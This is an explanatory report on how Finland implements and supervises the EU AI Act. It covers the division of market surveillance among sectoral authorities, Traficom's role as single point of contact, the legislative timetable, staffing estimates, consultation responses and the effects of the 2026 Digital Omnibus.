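# How Finland supervises the EU AI Act: many authorities, with Traficom as coordinator

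## What did the EU AI Act require Finland to do, and by when?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules begin to apply in stages. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without a national law. National authorities check compliance for most AI systems, and each country has to name these authorities, give them powers and set penalties. Finland did so in the Act on the supervision of certain AI systems (*laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta*), or the Supervision Act. This Act divides the work among many sectoral authorities, makes the transport and communications agency Traficom the country's single point of contact, and has one board impose all fines.

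### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The duties under the Act depend much more on what an AI system is for than on how it works. Software that scores written text might be subject to hardly any duties in a word game, but to heavy ones when a university uses it to choose students. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system in its own activity, has fewer.

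Article 5 bans some AI practices. The Supervision Act (Finlex, *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta*, 2025) describes most of them in its rules on fines. They include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, manipulation by techniques that people do not consciously notice, and predicting crimes from personality profiling alone. Article 5 also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet and, except for medical or safety purposes, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school.

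High-risk systems are legal, but only under strict conditions. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, such as those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A system can also be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as social benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. When the bill went to Parliament, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase* (2025) gave recruitment systems and systems for distributing social security benefits as examples. A provider can still conclude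 that its system poses no significant risk, even though it falls in a listed area. The provider must then document that assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, test the system, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and supply instructions for use. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the requirements. Deployers must have people oversee the system, store its logs for at least six months, and tell their employees before using it on them.

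Article 50 adds transparency obligations, which can apply to a system whether or not it is high-risk. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It must also mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. A deployer must disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

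For all other AI systems, including spam filters and most office software, the AI Act requires providers and deployers only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty applies to every category.

The European Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. Laitinen (2025), a specialist at the Finnish economy ministry, described this competence as exclusive in slides for the officials who follow EU digital law.

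In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office now also has sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. It has the same role for AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several kinds of system built on a company's own model, including those involving Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. So the AI Office generally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, but not a Finnish firm's customer-service bot built on a model bought from an outside supplier. A Finnish employer that uses the first chatbot remains under Finnish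 supervision as a deployer.

### Product supervision, extended to AI

The AI Act takes its method of enforcement from product safety law. A toy manufacturer, for example, checks its toy against the rules, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and starts selling, normally without asking the state for permission. Once products are on sale, a market surveillance authority picks some to examine, demands the papers, and orders the seller to correct or withdraw any that break the rules. An independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine some riskier products before they are sold. A notifying authority decides which organisations may act as notified bodies.

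The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi* (2025), the bill behind the Supervision Act, put AI inside this existing system. Most of the supervisors' powers come from the general Market Surveillance Act of 2016 and the EU's market surveillance regulation, so the Supervision Act could cover them fairly briefly.

Product-safety supervision suits a lift whose doors depend on an AI sensor. It suits a recruitment program less well, because the danger there is discrimination and the authority has to judge whether the program respects people's rights as well as whether it is safe. Among the areas listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body; providers assess the rest themselves.

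### What Articles 28, 70 and 99 left to the member states

Three articles of the AI Act contain most of Finland's obligations. Article 70 requires each country to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and to make one of the market surveillance authorities the single point of contact, according to the overview *The AI Act* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That authority is the contact for the Commission, other member states and the public. Countries could use one authority or several, "in accordance with the organisational needs of the Member State", according to the text of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Finland chose to use many, mainly to draw on expertise its authorities already had. Each country must also report to the Commission every two years on its authorities' money and staff.

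Article 28 concerns the notifying authorities, which assess, designate and monitor the notified bodies. Article 99 concerns penalties. The regulation sets the maximum fines and requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but each member state writes the rules for imposing them.

Finland had to do all of this by 2 August 2025. The deadline was a year before most of the AI Act's duties began to apply, so that companies would know their supervisor and assessors could be designated before the high-risk rules began.

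### The Finnish timetable

The ministry split the work in two. The first bill covered authorities and penalties, and a second was to deal chiefly with the regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under supervision. The first bill took the following course:

- **Autumn 2024:** The ministry prepares a draft, publishes it on 25 October and takes comments until 4 December.
- **8 May 2025:** The Government submits the bill, HE 46/2025, to Parliament.
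- **2 October 2025:** Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee gives its opinion.
- **November 2025:** The Commerce Committee reports on the bill and proposes amendments.
- **12 December 2025:** Parliament adopts the laws in its reply to the Government.
- **22 December 2025:** President Alexander Stubb confirms the Supervision Act.
- **1 January 2026:** The Act enters into force.

### Why Finland was five months late

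The original plan left some time to spare. On 26 September 2024, the ministry's slides still showed the new law taking effect in June 2025 (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2024). The five months between the end of the consultation and the submission of the bill used up that time. The Government's bill still named 2 August as the starting date, which left Parliament less than three months, including the summer, to consider it.

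According to the Commerce Committee's report on the bill (Talousvaliokunta, 2025), the bill arrived too late for the spring session's timetable for urgent government proposals, so Parliament took it up in the autumn. The Constitutional Law Committee then found that the bill could pass as an ordinary law only if its rules on fines were changed. Finland had already missed the deadline by then, so these objections did not cause the delay, but they gave the Commerce Committee more to rewrite. The committee decided that the law should take effect at the turn of the year, when other legislation was also due to take effect. That legislation included a reform of state administration that created the Finnish Supervisory Agency, one of the future AI supervisors, so the committee had to add the new agency to the bill.

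Like Finland, most member states were behind schedule one week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of the national designations. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choices into law.

The prohibitions bound everyone in Finland from 2 February 2025, but until the Supervision Act took effect, no Finnish authority had the power under the AI Act to investigate a breach, order a system off the market or have anyone fined. The Supervision Act's final section also excludes fines for prohibited practices that took place before 1 January 2026. A company that ran a banned emotion-recognition system in its offices in October 2025 and switched it off by Christmas therefore cannot be fined for it under the AI Act. Other laws, above all data protection law, still applied and would cover some of the same conduct.

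The third effect was that organisations wanting to become notified bodies, which assess high-risk AI systems, had nowhere to apply in Finland because it had no notifying authority. This looked more serious in 2025 than it does now, because the high-risk rules were then due to start in August 2026 and designation takes time.

The damage was probably small. Apart from the bans and the AI literacy duty, the only major obligations in force that autumn concerned general-purpose models, which were the AI Office's responsibility. It is unknown how many prohibited systems Finnish organisations were running, because nobody had the job of finding out.

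### What applies now, after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, adopted by the European Parliament and Council, gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities in many countries. Parliament passed the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have begun to apply. By then, Finland's authorities had been in place for almost seven months.

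| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prohibitions; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency obligations | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except for marking by older generators |
| Marking of synthetic content by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
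| High-risk systems in Annex III areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I product laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

As of early December 2026, the prohibitions, the AI literacy duty, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency obligations apply. The four-month grace period for older systems that generate synthetic content has just ended. The AI literacy duty has been relaxed, so organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

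The new prohibitions cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if the system exists for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. In Finland the Data Protection Ombudsman supervises Article 5 as a whole, which on its wording includes the additions. However, the list of finable practices on Finlex is the one Parliament enacted in December 2025, before the new bans existed, and does not include them.

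Authorities have nothing to enforce yet for high-risk systems. Their initial workload may also be lighter than one would expect from the starting dates, because a system lawfully on the market before its starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

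The Omnibus also eased the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them, provided that their existing designation has covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that need assessment under the AI Act, by moving it to the part of Annex I where sectoral law governs. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

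## Why did Finland divide supervision among existing authorities?

The economy ministry considered having a single supervisor before choosing several. According to the bill text published by Eduskunta, the Finnish Parliament, the Government rejected that option mainly to use existing expertise, but also because Finland already divided market surveillance by product and no single body had the skills to supervise AI in every sector. The bill named ten authorities for high-risk systems, all of which would have to learn about AI and might interpret the same rule differently.

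### One AI authority or many

The Government thought that a single authority would need very extensive help from the authorities that supervise products such as lifts and toys, and might still not have enough specialist knowledge of, say, medical devices. A single authority would, however, have brought the AI specialists together and probably applied the rules more uniformly. The existing authorities had also told the ministry that they lacked skills the new work required, which is a reason to build those skills in one authority instead of ten.

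The ministry assessed three candidates. Tukes, the Finnish Safety and Chemicals Agency, had long experience of checking products. Traficom supervised radio equipment and recreational boats. The Data Protection Ombudsman had no market surveillance tasks, but was willing to take them on for systems that mainly depend on personal data, as many but not all AI systems do. The Government found that none of the three was equipped for the whole job, and that the job was too large to add to any existing agency's work. A single authority would therefore have to be a new one, and Finland would have to pay to set it up and run it. If AI later spread so widely that one body could not cope, Finland would also have to pay to split it up.

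EU law also favored dividing supervision, since a central Finnish agency would have needed exceptions from the start. Under Article 74(3) of the AI Act, the authority that already supervises a product listed in section A of Annex I also supervises the AI in it, unless the country names another authority and ensures that the two coordinate. Article 74(8) gives data protection authorities part of the supervision of AI systems listed in Annex III.

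The Government illustrated the practical problem with lifts, which Tukes supervises. If a separate agency supervised the AI that acts as a lift's safety component, it and Tukes would have to agree on the boundary between their powers, perhaps case by case. The manufacturer would have to work out which agency to ask about each part.

This argument works well for lifts but less well for products that already have two supervisors. In its comments on the draft (Liikenne- ja viestintävirasto, *Lausuntopyyntö*, 2024), Traficom pointed out that several Annex I laws often apply to the same product. An internet-connected toy, for example, is both a toy and a piece of radio equipment, so under the divided model its maker may have to deal with both Tukes and Traficom. However, this overlap predates the AI Act, so the maker should already know both authorities.

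### How much expertise was there to build on?

The claim of existing expertise is correct for products, because every authority that the bill named for Annex I products was already a market surveillance authority. But the Annex III areas, such as recruitment and education, had never had market surveillance, and the Government gave most of them to the Data Protection Ombudsman, who had no experience of market surveillance.

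Knowledge of AI was even scarcer. Tukes told the ministry that it had no AI experience. The Energy Authority had not yet come across AI in its supervision, and the occupational safety authority had not found any in the machines and protective equipment it checks. The Financial Supervisory Authority had some knowledge, and the Ombudsman's office had more, since it already supervises how all kinds of AI systems process personal data.

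The Government argued that AI is spreading into every sector, so the existing authorities would have to learn about it whatever model Finland chose. It added that Traficom could employ the most specialised technical experts and have them help the other authorities. Fimea, the medicines agency, only partly agreed that sharing experts would work, because it would still need its own to judge systems that diagnose and treat patients. The saving from shared experts is therefore likely to be smallest in health care, where the Government thought AI was already advancing quickly.

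Finland did centralise two tasks. The Ombudsman supervises the prohibited practices, and Traficom supervises the transparency obligations for systems that are not high-risk. Dividing these tasks by sector would have left gaps, because a company can use a banned technique or run a chatbot in a sector that has no AI supervisor. The ministry also considered two other bodies for critical infrastructure but chose neither. The National Emergency Supply Agency works in partnership with companies, which is hard to combine with supervising them, and the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority had not been given a supervisory role under two related EU directives on infrastructure and cybersecurity.

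### Can a coordinator keep ten authorities in line?

In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that those authorities act as the single points of contact. Finland instead chose Traficom because it already coordinated national supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, and was about to do the same for the Data Act. Tukes ruled itself out because it hosts Finland's general liaison office for market surveillance. That office has to be independent of the surveillance authorities, but the AI Act requires the contact point to be one of them.

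The Government made Traficom responsible for consistent interpretation, but Traficom cannot order another authority to change its interpretation. It can only use cooperation, expert support and guidance. These are probably enough when authorities interpret a new rule differently because they have not discussed it, but they are less useful when authorities still disagree after discussing it.

A likely example, from Traficom's comments, is the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps to decide which systems are high-risk. Conflicting readings already existed in 2024. A recital of the AI Act suggests that a component used only for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure is not a safety component. But in a draft interpretation for radio equipment, the European Commission treated a product's cybersecurity elements as safety components. If Tukes and Traficom took different views of the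 same connected toy, its maker would not know whether the high-risk rules applied. Traficom could not settle the matter, though a court ruling or Commission guidance could.

Coordination is even less useful for settling disputes over which authority is responsible. In Oikeuskanslerinvirasto's *Lausuntopyyntö* (2024), the Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the Government's actions, found the divided model justified and lawful but objected that it could leave two authorities in charge of one activity. The draft made the Financial Supervisory Authority responsible for supervising AI used to price life and health insurance. Such pricing may also fall under the data protection rules on automated decisions, which the Ombudsman enforces. The draft did not explain what should happen when both authorities have responsibility.

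Only legislation can draw those boundaries. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee later found some of the provisions on competence ambiguous, and the Commerce Committee made them more precise. The overlap with data protection remains because the two EU laws apply side by side. A new AI agency would have had the same overlap. Only making the Ombudsman the sole AI supervisor would have removed it, but the Ombudsman had not offered to supervise products such as lifts.

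### What the consultation changed

The ministry received 116 comments on the draft in late 2024. It had asked named organisations for comments, but anyone could reply (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2024). According to the bill, several respondents supported the divided model, while some wanted to concentrate supervision in one authority or a few. The Government gave no count for either side, so the size of the opposition is unclear.

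Business groups mostly accepted the model, with reservations:

- The Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) supported it in Elinkeinoelämän keskusliitto's *Lausuntopyyntö* (2024). It wanted Traficom as the contact point because it saw no other good way to keep the quality of supervision even across more than ten authorities, and it warned that some were much readier than others.
- Technology Industries of Finland, or Teknologiateollisuus (2025), agreed with how the draft allocated the bans and the transparency obligations, but saw problems with clarity, the exchange of information and the efficient use of resources.
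- The telecoms and IT association was the most worried. FiCom's *Lausuntopyyntö* (2024) opened with a warning of fragmented enforcement and inconsistent supervision, though FiCom also acknowledged the value of sector knowledge and of sparing any one agency the full load.
- For the banks and insurers of Finance Finland, Karvinen (2024), in *Finanssiala ry:n lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi tekoälyasetuksen toimeenpanoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, asked the ministry to move credit scoring from the Ombudsman to the Financial Supervisory Authority.

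Tekniikan Akateemiset (TEK), the engineers' and architects' union, called supervision by sector a good solution in its *Lausuntopyyntö* (2024), but shared the concern about AI skills and uniform application. Kilpailu- ja kuluttajavirasto, the consumer authority, said in its *Lausuntopyyntö* (2024) that it was not the kind of authority the AI Act requires because it supervises how companies behave, not products.

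Among the rights bodies, the Data Protection Ombudsman's office was ready for the role but said it would need substantial resources. It might also have to separate some of its functions internally to stay impartial, because the bill made the Ombudsman both a supervisor and, for certain high-risk systems, a notified body. Amnesty International (2024) argued that the AI Act itself does not protect human rights as it should, an objection Finland could not have met by choosing different supervisors.

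The ministry kept the divided model but adjusted it. It responded to the fear of fragmentation mainly by giving Traficom an explicit duty to coordinate the other authorities. It also extended Traficom's expert support to the bodies that protect fundamental rights. It moved responsibility for water supply from the regional centre named in the draft to Tukes, because the centre had no capacity for market surveillance. The ministry also specified which companies the Financial Supervisory Authority supervises for credit scoring, which partly met Finance Finland's request.

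Many respondents wanted Traficom to advise companies in general about the AI Act. Traficom had offered to do this with about two more staff-years, and other respondents wanted it to become a national service point for business. The ministry preferred companies to get advice from the authority that knows their sector, and left the idea of a national service point for later study. Traficom may publish general guidance that it has written for the other authorities. Traficom's proposal looks better for a small company that does not yet know which sector's rules apply to it.

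The comments also changed who is subject to supervision. The draft had no provision on scope, and the Chancellor of Justice observed that lower authorities cannot supervise the country's two highest overseers of legality, the Chancellor and the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The Government exempted both from the Supervision Act, along with Parliament's legislative work and central office. The AI Act still applies to the two overseers, but the supervisory authorities cannot investigate or penalise them. Parliament later exempted all of its agencies, including the National Audit Office, on the Constitutional Law Committee's advice.

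### The evidence in Parliament

The same disagreement came up before the Commerce Committee in 2025. Several experts supported the divided model, while others called it expensive and administratively burdensome (Eduskunnan talousvaliokunta, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp*, 2025). The committee backed the Government's division of tasks and stressed that the authorities must cooperate and be able to get information from one another.

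Gramex (2025), a copyright society for recorded music, had a narrower request. It asked the committee to require copyright expertise at Traficom, which would supervise the labelling of deepfakes. It argued that an unlabelled imitation of a singer's voice can do the singer irreparable harm. Gramex acknowledged that the rules most important to its members concern the general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises, so more expertise at Traficom would help with only part of its problem. The committee endorsed strong expertise in general terms but did not mention copyright in its general reasoning.

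### 44.5 staff-years and no new money

In December 2024 the authorities gave the ministry their latest estimates of what they would need once supervision was fully running. A staff-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

| Authority | Staff-years, annually | Other annual costs | One-off costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traficom | 14 | Testing: about €1 million in total for 2027–2029 | None listed |
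| Tukes | 8 | €60,000 | €600,000 |
| Data Protection Ombudsman | 6 | €250,000 | €130,000 |
| Financial Supervisory Authority | 4 | €35,000 | €250,000 and 0.5 staff-years |
| Valvira (welfare and health) | 3 | €50,000 | €250,000 |
| Customs | 3 | Possible IT costs | None listed |
| Fimea | 2.5 | €30,000 | €80,000 and 1 staff-year |
| Energy Authority | 2 | Possible IT costs | None listed |
| Occupational safety authority | 2 | None listed | None listed |
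| Southwest Finland regional agency | 1 | None listed | None listed |

The Finnish Supervisory Agency has since taken over the tasks planned for Valvira and the regional agency. The total in the bill is 44.5 staff-years, although the individual figures add up to 45.5. With other costs included, the annual cost is about €4.8 million, and building up the capacity would cost about €1.9 million more. These figures exclude the regulatory sandbox.

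In 2021 the Commission expected the AI Act to require 1 to 25 staff-years in each member state. Finland's estimate is far above that range, which lends some support to the critics who called the divided model expensive. It does not prove them right, because the final AI Act differs from the proposal the Commission assessed, and the Finnish Government published no comparable figure for a single authority. The estimates are also uncertain, because hardly anyone knew how many high-risk systems were in use or in development in Finland. Traficom had asked the ministry to find out, since testing a single system could cost €150,000 to €200,000.

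Despite these requests, the Government sought no extra money in the 2025 budget. It told the authorities to cover the new work by becoming more efficient and moving staff from other tasks. It reasoned that most of the supervision would not begin for a year or more, and that by then it would be easier to judge from experience what was needed. Yet the Government also wanted the authorities to advise companies early, so that fewer cases would need enforcement later, and it conceded in the same bill that they could not afford to give enough advice.

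Customs objected during the drafting that it was in no position to take on new tasks, and the Chancellor of Justice asked the ministry to reconsider Customs' role, but Customs stayed on the list. The future supervisors told the Commerce Committee that they needed additional resources. The committee agreed that the costs should count as an investment in Finland's AI capability, but the plan it described in November 2025 would still begin by reallocating existing funds.

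Traficom was in the most difficult position, because the whole model relies on it for coordination and expert help. In *Valiokunnan lausunto LiVL 8/2025 vp* (2025), Parliament's Transport and Communications Committee noted that the agency had requested 14 more staff-years while facing planned cuts of about €14 million a year for 2026–2029. The cuts amount to 14 per cent of its budget-funded operating expenses and roughly eight times the €1.73 million a year that Traficom expected its AI tasks to cost from 2027. The committee heard that even basic advice to companies was at risk, and that Traficom could not carry out its existing cybersecurity work to the required standard.

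The postponement of the high-risk rules has since given the authorities more time. This helps Tukes and the Energy Authority more than Traficom or the Ombudsman, because the latter two have already begun work on the transparency obligations and the prohibited practices.

### What other countries planned

When the Finnish Government prepared the bill, most member states were still planning how to supervise the Act, so the bill's comparison of countries reflects their plans in early 2025. Spain had gone furthest towards a single authority by setting up AESIA, the EU's first dedicated AI supervisor. Preliminary information suggested that AESIA would handle market surveillance, inspections and penalties, and serve as the contact point. In Germany, unconfirmed reports suggested that supervision would go to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates the energy, telecoms, postal and rail networks.

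The Netherlands planned something closer to the Finnish model. Existing authorities would supervise products, with the authority for digital infrastructure as a separate coordinator for that side, and the data protection authority would handle the prohibited practices and most of Annex III. Spain also planned to share supervision, because its health and labour authorities were to keep their own powers alongside AESIA's.

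## Which authority supervises what, and what does Traficom do?

Eight market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems in Finland. The responsible authority depends on the product that contains the AI, or on what people use the AI for. The table follows sections 3–5 of the Supervision Act, as Parliament passed it in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 162/2025 vp* (2025). The bill listed ten, but the Finnish Supervisory Agency now does the work of three of them, including occupational safety.

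| Authority | Products (Annex I) | Uses (Annex III and other rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Tukes | Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, equipment for explosive atmospheres, most toys, consumers' protective equipment | Safety components in water supply and in parts of gas supply |
| Customs | Toys, in the cases that toy safety and market surveillance law give it | None |
| Traficom | Radio equipment, recreational boats | Safety components in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure; transparency obligations for systems that are not high-risk |
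| Finnish Supervisory Agency | Protective equipment for work, cableways | Public benefits and services, emergency calls and patient triage |
| Fimea | Medical devices, including laboratory diagnostics | None |
| Energy Authority | None | Safety components in electricity and heating supply and for gas network operators |
| Data Protection Ombudsman | None | Biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes; credit scoring outside the financial sector; all prohibited practices |
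| Financial Supervisory Authority | None | Life and health insurance pricing; credit scoring by firms it supervises; benefit decisions by unemployment funds, insurers and pension institutions |

The Finnish Act refers to most of these products and uses only by their number in the EU AI Act's annexes, so a company has to read both laws to find its supervisor.

The Digital Omnibus on AI left all eight authorities in place but reduced what two of them supervise. As passed, the Supervision Act also assigned AI in consumer machinery to Tukes and AI in machinery for work to the Finnish Supervisory Agency. Since the Omnibus left machinery to sectoral law, those provisions no longer appear to apply to anything, and the table omits them. The two authorities still supervise the machines themselves and will presumably also check the AI requirements due to be added to the machinery rules.

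The economy ministry's (TEM) working group noted in December 2025 that Finland would have to amend the new Act, especially the rules on penalties, if the Omnibus passed, according to the minutes in *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 30. kokous* (2025).

### Why the Ombudsman's office counts 15 bodies

The Data Protection Ombudsman's office puts the number of regulators at 15, according to MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* (2026). The difference comes from the authorities that protect fundamental rights. *AI Act*, an overview by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists eight of them: the Data Protection Ombudsman, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, the Ombudsman for Equality, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, the Chancellor of Justice, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, the occupational safety administration and the Consumer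 Ombudsman. The Data Protection Ombudsman is also one of the eight market surveillance authorities, so the two lists together contain 15 bodies. There may be only 14 separate organisations, because the Finnish Supervisory Agency now acts as the occupational safety authority.

Under the AI Act, the rights bodies can obtain documentation about high-risk systems in the Annex III areas and, if that does not settle the matter, ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested, but they cannot order a system off the market. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman could use these powers when someone complains that a program for allocating benefits treats a minority worse than others. Until the high-risk rules apply, however, many providers will have little of that documentation.

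### One bank, three supervisors

Suppose a Finnish bank uses one AI system to rank job applicants, another to score loan applicants, and a chatbot to answer customers. The Ombudsman supervises the hiring tool because employment is one of its areas. The Financial Supervisory Authority supervises the credit scoring because it already supervises the bank. Traficom supervises the chatbot if the bank or its supplier built it on another company's model. Traficom checks that customers can tell they are dealing with a machine.

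Small changes can move a system from one authority to another:

- If the hiring tool interviews applicants by chat, the Ombudsman also checks that they know it is a machine. The authority for a high-risk system supervises its transparency too.
- If a phone retailer outside financial supervision uses the same credit scoring software, the Ombudsman is in charge of that use. The software's maker then has two supervisors for one product.
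- If the bank uses AI to read the moods of its call-centre staff, it probably breaks a prohibition, which is a matter for the Ombudsman.

In this example, only the chatbot rules and the prohibition apply today. The hiring and credit scoring rules apply from December 2027. From then on, the Financial Supervisory Authority will also have to report to the European Central Bank any findings that could matter for the central bank's supervision of banks.

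### The Data Protection Ombudsman's several roles

The Ombudsman has the widest remit of any authority under the Act. It supervises most of the Annex III areas and every prohibited practice, and it is one of the fundamental-rights authorities. It also continues to enforce data protection law.

When the police or another law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority intends to use a high-risk biometric system, section 11 of the Act also makes the Ombudsman the notified body that assesses it. The Ombudsman could therefore assess a single face recognition system before the police start using it, supervise it afterwards, check how the police handle personal data, and protect the rights of the people the system identifies.

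The advantage is that a public authority, rather than a company paid by the system's maker, examines some of the most intrusive AI the state can buy. The drawback is that the Ombudsman may later have to find fault with a system its own office approved. The office raised the question of impartiality during the consultation, but the Act does not require it to separate the two functions.

### Who appoints the other assessors

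Finland has four notifying authorities for other notified bodies. The economy ministry handles applications from organisations that want to assess biometric systems or the AI in toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Traficom does the same for radio equipment and boats, and Fimea for medical devices. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health covers protective equipment and cableways, and also covered machinery until the Omnibus moved it.

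An organisation applying to become a notified body needs a certificate from Tukes's accreditation unit showing that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The notifying authority then decides whether to designate it. Because notified bodies perform a public task, their employees and those of their subcontractors are liable under criminal law in the same way as officials. A provider that disagrees with a notified body's decision can ask the body to review it.

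### What Traficom can and cannot do

As the single point of contact, Traficom organises cooperation between the AI supervisors, the fundamental-rights bodies and the general liaison office for market surveillance at Tukes. It deals with the EU's cooperation bodies and with authorities in other member states. It also lends its experts to the Finnish supervisors and rights bodies and reports to the Commission on the fines Finland imposes.

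To do this, Traficom can demand the information it needs from the market surveillance authorities and the sanctions board, free of charge and even if it is confidential. It can pass on what is necessary to the Commission. As section 6 is worded, the right to demand information does not cover bodies that only protect fundamental rights, although Traficom must coordinate with them too.

Traficom's role as coordinator does not let it overrule another authority or take over that authority's case. If the Ombudsman considers a recruitment program high-risk and Traficom does not, the Ombudsman can still proceed.

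Finland has reused this division for cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products, and Finland's supplementary rules were due to take effect on 1 June 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Finland proposes rules for EU Cyber Resilience Act*, Traficom is the main supervisor under these rules, but the AI Act authorities supervise high-risk AI systems. Authorities with little cybersecurity experience will probably need help from Traficom's experts.

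### Supervision since January 2026

Traficom's largest new task began on 2 August 2026, when the transparency obligations started to apply. Traficom published guidance on 20 August, *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026), and noted that the obligations had already raised many questions among those who must follow them.

Under the guidance, companies may design their own labels as long as these meet the AI Act's requirements. Traficom recommends the Commission's guidelines, code of practice and icons but does not require them. People must get the information clearly by the time they first use the system or see the content. An AI-generated picture needs no visible label if it is too unrealistic for anyone to mistake it for authentic, and the publisher does not have to tell Traficom that it has left the label out. Someone who makes a deepfake purely for private purposes does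 not have to disclose it.

Anyone can report a suspected breach. Traficom asks people first to check for a label, consider whether the content could mislead, and if necessary ask the producer how it was made. Asking the producer works better for a company's advertisement than for an anonymous video, whose maker is unlikely to answer. Traficom handles the reports and advises companies. It planned to publish more detailed instructions on the obligations and on reporting breaches.

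The Financial Supervisory Authority (Finanssivalvonta) has started by surveying how widely financial firms use AI. Its *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistyy nopeasti finanssisektorilla* (2026) reported that 93 per cent of responding firms used AI or planned to within two years. The Authority expected investment to keep growing and stressed risk management, clear responsibilities and non-discrimination. The figure covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how many credit scoring or insurance pricing systems the Authority will have to supervise from December 2027.

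### The unfinished law on a regulatory sandbox

The second bill would have Traficom run the regulatory sandbox that the AI Act requires. The ministry took comments on a draft until 2 June 2025. The Swedish version of the Finnish Government's draft is titled *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen*.

Under the draft, a company applies to Traficom, which consults the authority that would supervise the finished system. Traficom then draws up a document listing the authorities involved in the project and their tasks. The authorities may share confidential information about the project. They cannot fine a provider for breaching the AI Act if it follows the agreed plan and, in good faith, the competent authority's instructions.

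The law still applies in the sandbox. Valtiovarainministeriö (2025), the finance ministry, pointed out in its comments that a company testing a financial service would still need the usual licence or registration.

The draft also covers matters outside the sandbox:

- The authorities for the Annex III areas would approve tests of high-risk systems in real conditions.
- The Energy Authority, Tukes and Traficom would keep confidential registers of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.
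- The police and other investigators would need a court's permission to identify people from recordings with remote biometric identification, with an exception for the first identification of a possible suspect. In urgent cases they could start at once but would have to bring the matter to court within 48 hours.

The finance ministry wanted the court procedure to cover real-time identification as well, because Finnish law had allowed Customs to use such identification before the AI Act.

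Several respondents to the consultation objected that Traficom cannot make decisions that bind another market surveillance authority, such as admitting a system to the sandbox or assigning that authority tasks there. Section 6 shows the same weakness in Traficom's position. In June 2025 the working group discussed whether Traficom should instead have to follow the other authority's view, according to TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 26. kokous* (2025). It also asked whose advice would protect a company from fines, which matters to a toy maker, for instance, if Traficom and Tukes give it different answers.

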